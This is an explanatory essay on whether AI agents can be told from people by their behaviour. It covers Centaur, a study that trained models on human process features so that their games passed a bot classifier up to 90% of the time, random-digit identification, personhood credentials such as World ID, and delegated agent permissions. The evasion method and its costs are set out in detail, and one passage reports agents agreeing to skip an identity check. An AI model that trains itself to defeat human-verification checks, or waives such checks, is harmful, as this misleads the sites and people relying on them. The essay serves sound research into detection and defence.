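For the tests of imitation, the researchers turned to Centaur, the model trained on 10.7 million human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe how they built it. They collected records of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from everything that came before it. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and took about five days on one graphics chip. (Rmus and her co-author Thomas Griffiths also worked on Centaur.)

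Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama (both are geometric means, calculated from the reported errors). It also predicted choices better in experiments it was not trained on, including one on logical reasoning, and its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

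To pass as a person, however, a model has to play a whole game by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this is harder than predicting a person's next choice. Suppose one of two options pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then the other one does. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, because people mostly do. But when it plays the game itself, it can keep choosing the first option long after the switch.

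Centaur had a version of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues, who had reached a more favourable conclusion, also let Centaur play. In one gambling task it earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another task, its runs showed the same mixture of strategies as a group of people. That variety matters for detection because a thousand sessions that all resembled the average person would be easy to notice. But Namazova and colleagues found that in the first task Centaur, unlike people,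 did not adjust its choices to the number of rounds left.

Counting how often a model chooses each option would miss many such failures. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models tried to work out a player's strategy from a record of play and then imitate it. They got the strategy wrong in 282 cases, but in 42% of these the overall frequencies of their choices were within a total variation distance of 0.02 from the right ones. A detector therefore needs features that depend on the order of choices, such as what someone does after a loss.

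### Training on choices and on features

Rmus and colleagues tested imitation on three tasks that they could turn into text: the Iowa Gambling Task, the card sorting test and the information sampling task. They used ten features, all describing choices, such as the rate of switching after a loss and the drop in accuracy when the sorting rule changes. Unlike the mouse and typing features that caught agents in other experiments, these don't depend on how software delivers a click, so this is a cleaner test of whether people behave in a way that agents can't copy.

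The researchers trained five downloadable models, four versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.3, in two ways. In the first, they trained each model on individual human choices, much as Centaur's developers did, but used only data from the task in question. A model trained this way can get each choice nearly right and still play less like a person over a whole game, because small errors add up.

The other method also trains on individual choices, but adds a penalty for process features that differ from the human average. For each feature, the penalty is

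((model's value − human average) / human standard deviation)²,

and the training adds up these penalties, giving some features more weight than others. Suppose that people switch decks after 60% of losses, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the model switches after 90%. The penalty is (30/20)² = 2.25. If training brings the model down to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.25.

The method works directly with the model's probabilities, so training can shift them immediately, without waiting for the model to finish many games. If the model has just picked deck C and now gives decks A, B, C and D probabilities of 15%, 10%, 30% and 45%, its estimated rate of repeating a choice is 30%, and its estimated rate of choosing a safe deck (C or D) is 75%.

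The researchers then ran the finished games through a classifier they had trained to tell people from off-the-shelf models. A game passed if the classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of being human. The table shows the share of games that passed, with averages for the models the researchers trained.

| Model | Features used in training | Other features of the same task | Features of a different task |
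|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–8% | – | – |
| The five downloadable models before training | 3–18% | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| The five models trained on human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| The five models trained on process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

(The first column refers to the ten features in the penalty. The models in the first four rows never trained on them, but the classifier judged them by the same ten.)

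The most successful model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, passed 90.5% of the time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, passed 74% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need a large model. This kind of training doesn't need much data either. Each model learned from the records of about 50 people. Each model's training ran on a single graphics chip, and improvement usually levelled off after about 100 training steps.

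### What a pass rate of 66% means

The classifier doesn't pass every real person, so comparing the 66% with 100% would overstate how far the imitators fell short of people. Rmus and colleagues don't report how many real people it misjudged, which is the number a website would need most.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.89 and passed about 8% of runs by the eight untrained models in the table. If the scores of people and models form bell curves of equal width, it passed only about 62% of people. The models trained on process features would then have passed slightly more often than real people, and the best of them much more often. This estimate is rough and can't replace the missing figure for people, because the true curves may have other shapes.

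The pass rate also depends on which models the classifier was trained on. The paper reports that a classifier trained on people and four off-the-shelf models passed 79% of Centaur's runs, compared with 44% for the other classifier, even though it was better at recognising ordinary agents, with an AUC of 0.97. A high AUC against known agents is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will catch an imitator.

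The test was unfair to the defender in that Rmus and colleagues never trained the classifier on any of the imitators, whereas a website that discovered such an agent could add its sessions to the training data. The large Llama model had a high pass rate, but its features in the information sampling task were still on average 0.76 standard deviations away from the human average. One feature with a gap of that size gives an AUC of about 0.70. The model apparently differed from the other agents without closely resembling people, so a retrained classifier could probably catch some of its runs.

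Retraining the classifier would do little against the smallest model. Its ten features differed from the human averages by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, whereas two random samples of people as large as the groups in this comparison would typically differ by about 0.1. There was therefore nothing left to detect in these averages. The classifier could still use unusual combinations of features, but no detector can succeed once the whole distribution matches the human one.

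### Hidden features and new tasks

The last two columns of the table allow a more hopeful reading. Training on one set of features carried over only partly to other features of the same task, and hardly at all to a different task. In an article about the study, Roundtable concludes that the test is robust as long as an agent does not know how the site will evaluate it. The paper suggests that a site could keep generating new tasks, so attackers would have to start again each time.

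Roundtable calls this a Process Turing Test. In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. In the new version, the judge tries to tell them apart by how they arrived at their answers. Agrawal connects this to the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that we can describe any system that processes information at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Agrawal thinks Turing's test covers only part of the first level, and that a better test would also examine procedures and physical behaviour such as typing.

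The experiments can't show that an agent that passes thinks like a person, although the name may suggest that it must. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) points out that Rmus and colleagues define equivalence statistically, as behaviour that is indistinguishable on measures chosen for a particular task. This definition is enough for a website, which only needs to tell people and agents apart, but it also means that an attacker only has to match those measures.

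The gaps between imitators and people give a rough idea of how much protection hidden features and new tasks might offer. For the models trained on process features, the average gap was 0.36 standard deviations on hidden features of the same task and 0.66 on a different task. If every feature provided independent evidence, a site that wanted to catch 95% of these agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people would need about 84 hidden features from the same tasks, or about 25 features from new ones. But features of the same task are rarely independent, since someone who often switches decks after a loss will also repeat fewer choices overall. New tasks therefore look like the better defence, though a site would still need several of them to get 25 features.

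The advantage of new tasks depends on the attacker having trained only on old ones. Centaur's developers trained it on many tasks at once, and its results are harder to reconcile with the hopeful reading. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, lists the Iowa Gambling Task among the model's training experiments, but not card sorting or information sampling. Two of the three tasks were therefore new to Centaur, and it still passed 44% of the time. Its average gap from people was smallest on information sampling (0.15 standard deviations) and largest on card sorting (0.76).

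Centaur's results also weaken the case for hidden features. It passed 43% of the time on the features the researchers had left out, slightly more than the 39% for models trained on the other features of the same tasks. Centaur's training on 160 experiments did not tie it to a particular list of measurements. An attacker with a similar model could do fairly well without knowing what the site measures.

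The records for training such models are growing. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many people as in Centaur's training data. Smaller models are getting the same kind of training, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests some of them on 18 experiments that were not in that data. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate people. On a test of simulated customers for which it had no specific training, its reactions matched people's almost as well as real users' did (93.2 compared with 93.5). The test consists of conversations, so it provides little evidence about card games, but it does show that imitation can carry over to new situations.

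Success at imitating people in one task doesn't always carry over to another. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) gave models written descriptions of how people had behaved in one family of games and asked them to play another. The descriptions sometimes improved the imitation and sometimes made it worse. The study used instructions rather than training, which may explain why its results were less consistent than Centaur's.

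Roundtable also argues that models are not becoming more human as they become more capable. The study supports this for ordinary models. Before any training, the smallest Qwen model was closer to people on average than any of the three far larger commercial models. The title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* and the finding that instruction-tuned models are worse than base models at choosing random numbers also suggest this. A site could therefore expect the next commercial agent to remain recognisable, unless its maker wants it to seem human. But this does not help against an attacker who trains a model on human records, because they can start from any downloadable model.

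A defender who relies on new tasks needs human records too. Rmus and colleagues used 97 people from one recruitment platform, and they caution that "human-like" in their study means similar to that group. A website with visitors of all ages in many countries would need a larger and more varied sample before it could use a new task to turn anyone away. An attacker needs only enough records to resemble some plausible group of people, and about 50 were enough in this experiment. The attacker could start collecting them as soon as the task appeared on the site.

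Agrawal proposes other signals that would take longer to copy, such as how attention fades and how errors cluster when someone is tired. These might well be more durable, since an imitator would have to keep up a consistent pattern for a long time. The study does not test them, because its task has ten rounds and ends within a minute, which is too short to tire anyone. A site using these signals would have to watch its visitors for much longer.

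## Can variable behaviour prove personhood?

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person, and often that this person holds only one. A service may want to know up to four things:

- A person is present now, for example on a video call.
- A person is behind the account, even if an agent is doing the work, for example selling a bicycle for its owner.
- This person has only one account, which matters for polls, free trials and concert tickets.
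- This is the same person as before, which matters a great deal to a bank.

Human-like behaviour is most useful for showing that someone is present. If no agent could imitate the way a person moves a mouse, detecting that movement would show that somebody was there. It wouldn't show who that person was or who was doing the thinking. For example, CAPTCHA-solving services employ people, and some survey participants click by hand while a language model writes their answers.

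Behaviour is poor evidence of whether a person is behind an account. The bicycle seller's agent behaves like an agent even though its owner is a real person, and a fraudster can open an account by hand and give it to an agent an hour later.

Behaviour can show that someone has just one account, or is the same person as before, only if it differs between people and stays stable over time. The digits people make up when asked to be random meet both conditions surprisingly well.

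### Recognising people by their random digits

Schulz and colleagues asked 115 people to each produce two series of 300 digits, 40 minutes apart and at one digit per second, in order to match the series to the people who produced them.

Like Schulz's earlier program for predicting people's digits, the method counts near matches as well as exact ones. It measures how close a match is by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to make it exact. For example, 3 4 2 1 is one swap away from 4 3 2 1. Near matches help because people seem to reuse favourite patterns with small changes.

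To measure how common 4 3 2 1 is in a series, a program compares it with the digits at every position. Each comparison adds 1/(1 + edit distance) to a total, so an exact match adds 1 and a string one change away adds 1/2. The program divides the total by the length of the series to get the pattern's score. It scores nearly all patterns of a given length this way, then puts the scores on a common scale.

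If aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of pattern i in two series, the distance between the series is

√(Σ tanh²(aᵢ − bᵢ)).

The function tanh leaves small differences almost unchanged but keeps all of them between −1 and 1, so a few unusual patterns can't dominate the result. A small distance suggests that the same person produced both series.

Using six-digit patterns, the program distinguished same-person pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.965. Comparing only how often people used each digit gave an AUC of 0.918. Six-digit patterns were useless when the program counted only exact matches, presumably because few of them recur within 300 digits.

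The patterns did not seem to come from birthdays, phone numbers or postcodes, so knowing these would probably not help an impostor. The patterns also appeared stable over a week, but only 20 people were retested. Accuracy was slightly lower in the retest, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may have been too small to reveal a real decline.

An AUC of 0.965 is impressive for a psychology experiment but weak for a login. If the distances for returning users and for strangers form bell curves of equal width, a site that accepted 95% of returning users would accept about 18% of strangers. Each login would also take five minutes.

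### Why recognition is not enough

The method needs an earlier series for comparison, so it can't assess an unknown visitor. It also doesn't show that a known visitor is human, because language models have recognisable habits too when they try to be random, as Richardeau and colleagues found. If a model opened the account, a match would suggest only that the same model had returned.

Checking that each person has only one account is harder still, because the site has to compare every newcomer with all its existing users. With a million users and an 18% chance of a false match, a newcomer would falsely match about 180,000 of them. To wrongly match fewer than 1% of newcomers, the site would need a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. As a rough estimate under the same bell-curve assumption, it would then recognise only about one in 900 people who opened a second account, which is far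 from accurate enough.

An attacker could also give each account a recording of a different person's behaviour. Different behaviour therefore can't prove that two accounts have different owners, even though similar behaviour can suggest that they share one.

Where recognition works, it creates a privacy problem. Two sites that collected random digits from visitors could compare them and link a person's accounts, even if that person had used different names and deleted their cookies. The way someone chooses digits is also harder to change than a leaked password. The data may be medically sensitive too, since researchers have used the same task to study Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia.

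### Checking a person once

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that each issuer give a person at most one credential. They also require that nobody can use it to link that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

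Adler and colleagues distrust behavioural filters because they expect the differences between people and AI systems to shrink. Agents can learn from recordings of people, and can vary their behaviour so that a site can't identify a large group of them by one shared pattern. A site could then block most agents only by blocking many people too.

Credentials instead depend on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. Adler and colleagues said AI systems could do neither in 2024. The assumption about cryptography needs more caution now that AI is much better at mathematics, so an issuer should be able to replace its cryptographic methods.

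One possible system works as follows:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before. It can use identity documents, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people already enrolled. Relying on other people's word makes duplicates harder to catch, because someone with several circles of friends might enrol through each of them.
2. The applicant's phone creates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones, while the private key stays with the applicant.
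3. When the person visits a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the site that the phone holds a private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from the credential and the site's identity. The number might be 4821 every time the person registers at a certain forum, so the forum would notice a second registration. At a ticket shop it might be 9037, and the two sites could not tell that both numbers came from the same credential. (Real nullifiers are much longer.)

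The site can therefore limit accounts per person without knowing anyone's name. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a site that accepted five issuers might have to allow five accounts per person. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power.

Software could use a credential while its holder is asleep, so proving that the holder is present requires a fresh check. For video calls on Zoom, the identity system World ID compares its stored record with a live selfie and the current video image, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

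### Loans, sales and exclusion

People can lend their credentials to agents. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating account to an agent to run a romance scam. They argue that this does less harm than a thousand fake accounts, since each person can lend only one. They suggest catching it by looking for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. So a site that uses credentials may still need to monitor behaviour.

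People can also sell their credentials. In May 2023, credentials from World, then called Worldcoin, sold for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The project acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures. Credentials that expire quickly are worth less to a buyer, but their rightful owners must renew them more often.

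A dishonest issuer could create false credentials for its own use, and a government could deny credentials to its critics. Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, points out in MIT News' *3 Questions* that enrolling in person may be dangerous for some people. Many others lack the necessary documents. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification.

### Where these schemes stand in 2026

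World ID is the best-known scheme. The company behind it told Axios that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, up from 6 million in July 2024 (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). Only about 1.1 million of the 17.9 million were in North America, so a site there that required a World ID would exclude nearly everyone.

Users can verify themselves with a selfie, an official identity document or an iris scan, and each service decides which it requires. World ranks the selfie lowest, according to Biometric Update, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake selfies. World has a financial interest in persuading services that they need its product. Its foundation raised $52 million in July 2026 by selling the project's cryptocurrency, as Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human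 infrastructure*. Sam Altman, who co-founded the company, also runs OpenAI, where two of the credentials paper's lead authors worked. In that paper, Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World ID.

The European Union is developing a digital wallet for identity cards, driving licences and other documents. Adler and colleagues list it among related efforts to let people prove facts about themselves while revealing little else. Member states were supposed to offer it by 24 December 2026, but a Latvian official said practically none would, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

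In the meantime, some services ask people to identify themselves. According to the identity company Okta, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would require an official identity document and a live selfie for some new accounts. This may be effective, but it removes the anonymity that credentials are meant to preserve.

### What a forgery costs

A behavioural check, like a password, can be worthwhile by Agrawal's cost standard even if someone eventually learns to forge it. Agrawal thinks behaviour has an advantage because sites can measure it cheaply, while attackers have to forge it across millions of sessions. Continuous checks might also reveal when a person hands over to an agent, which a credential shown at login would miss.

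Agrawal gives no figures for the cost of forgery. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 on recording people and training an imitator, and each attempt then costs one cent. Over a million attempts, the average cost is two cents per attempt. If the detector stops 90% of them, each successful account costs 20 cents.

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells ready-made Gmail accounts from about $1.37. At that price, forgery would be profitable unless the detector stopped more than 98.5% of attempts. But the seller also has to pay for things like phone numbers, and running a language model may cost more than a cent. At ten cents per attempt, each successful account would cost $1.10, and the business would barely be worthwhile.

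A large number of sessions therefore weakens Agrawal's argument, because the attacker can spread the cost of building the imitator over all of them. A defender can prevent this by repeatedly changing the test. If the attacker had to spend another $10,000 after every 10,000 attempts, each successful account would cost about $10. But the defender would also have to pay for new human data after each change.

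If a site requires credentials, anyone who wants another account must either steal a credential or get another person to cooperate. At $30 each, credentials for 100,000 accounts would cost $3 million, compared with $20,000 for forged behaviour in the original example. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of credentials over behavioural checks, because a buyer can reuse one credential on many sites. The $30 price is also old, and nobody knows whether 100,000 credentials would be for sale.

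Agrawal's argument is more convincing for stolen accounts than for new ones. An attacker who opens a new account can imitate anyone, but a thief who takes over an existing account has to imitate its owner. That requires recordings of the owner, so the thief can't use one set of recordings for thousands of victims. Roundtable, Agrawal's company, admits that how well agents can fake these patterns is still an open question.

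Wrongly stopping customers can also cost the defender money, even if measuring their mouse movements costs almost nothing. If a shop with a million customers stops 1% of them by mistake, and a tenth of those give up, it loses 1,000 customers.

### Agents that act with permission

A shop may welcome a customer's agent that fails every test of human behaviour, because the shop mainly needs to know whether the customer authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed message tied to the details of the transaction (*Provable Authority*, 2026). Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants identify registered agents and link them to customers.

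A signature doesn't show what kind of visitor sent a request. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACAPTCHA* that a person, a script and an agent can all use the same credentials. The difference hardly matters to a shop that knows who will pay.

Proof of personhood matters more when supplies are limited. One agent identity can run as hundreds of copies at once, according to *AI Identity* (2026), so a limit of one ticket per agent would be easy to evade. The limit has to apply to the person who sent the agents. World's AgentKit makes this possible by letting verified people delegate their World ID to agents (Snow, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, 2026). A site could then count all of a person's agents towards one allowance.

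Such permission should be limited in scope and time, and the agent should not be able to pass it on, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends. The language model should not enforce these rules. In an experiment that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites, agents sometimes agreed to skip the identity check.

The chain of permission can also begin with an account that no person controls. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, notes that these chains normally start from a key or an account, and that no standard component shows a live person was present. Zagarella proposes adding one, but the document is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

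Adler and colleagues expect honest agents to have a reason to identify themselves, since sites would become suspicious of agents that didn't. However, an agent pretending to be a person can blend in by not signing, since people don't have an agent signature either. If most honest agents sign, agents will make up a smaller share of the unsigned visitors, so a larger share of the detector's flags will be false.

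### People whose behaviour is unusual

A detector's baseline for human behaviour depends on the people its makers recorded. All participants in Schulz and colleagues' study reported good health and no history of neurological or psychiatric illness. The researchers excluded 12 people who had paused for more than 15 seconds and three who had used the digits too unevenly. A detector on a website would also have to classify visitors who are ill, distracted or slow.

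Like screen readers, other assistive software can make people's behaviour look automated. Dictation software may enter a whole phrase at once, and someone who controls a computer with their eyes or a single switch may not produce ordinary mouse movements. Age, tremor or arthritis can change the timing of clicks and key presses.

A low average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 2% of a site's human visitors use assistive software, and that the detector wrongly flags 60% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is about 2.2%, which looks acceptable, but more than half of the people wrongly flagged use assistive software. Testing them again doesn't help much, because they are still using the software that caused the first error.

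Adler and colleagues describe a similar problem with speech. In their invented example, a man who can no longer speak fluently uses an AI tool that reproduces his voice, and companies that screen calls for AI voices keep flagging him. Even a perfect detector of artificial speech would flag him, because the voice is artificial even though he decides what to say.

A site could compare each visitor's behaviour with their own past behaviour instead of with an average. This would accommodate people who have a stable tremor or regularly use a screen reader, but the site would have to store data that may reveal a disability. The method also fails on a first visit, and it might lock someone out after an injury or a change of software.

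Another solution is to let people who fail the behavioural check prove they are human another way. The alternative has to be secure, because attackers will use whichever route is easier, as they did with audio CAPTCHAs. A personhood credential would be harder to abuse than an audio puzzle. But some of the people who need it most may be unable to travel to an issuer or complete a biometric scan, so the site would also need staff to help them.
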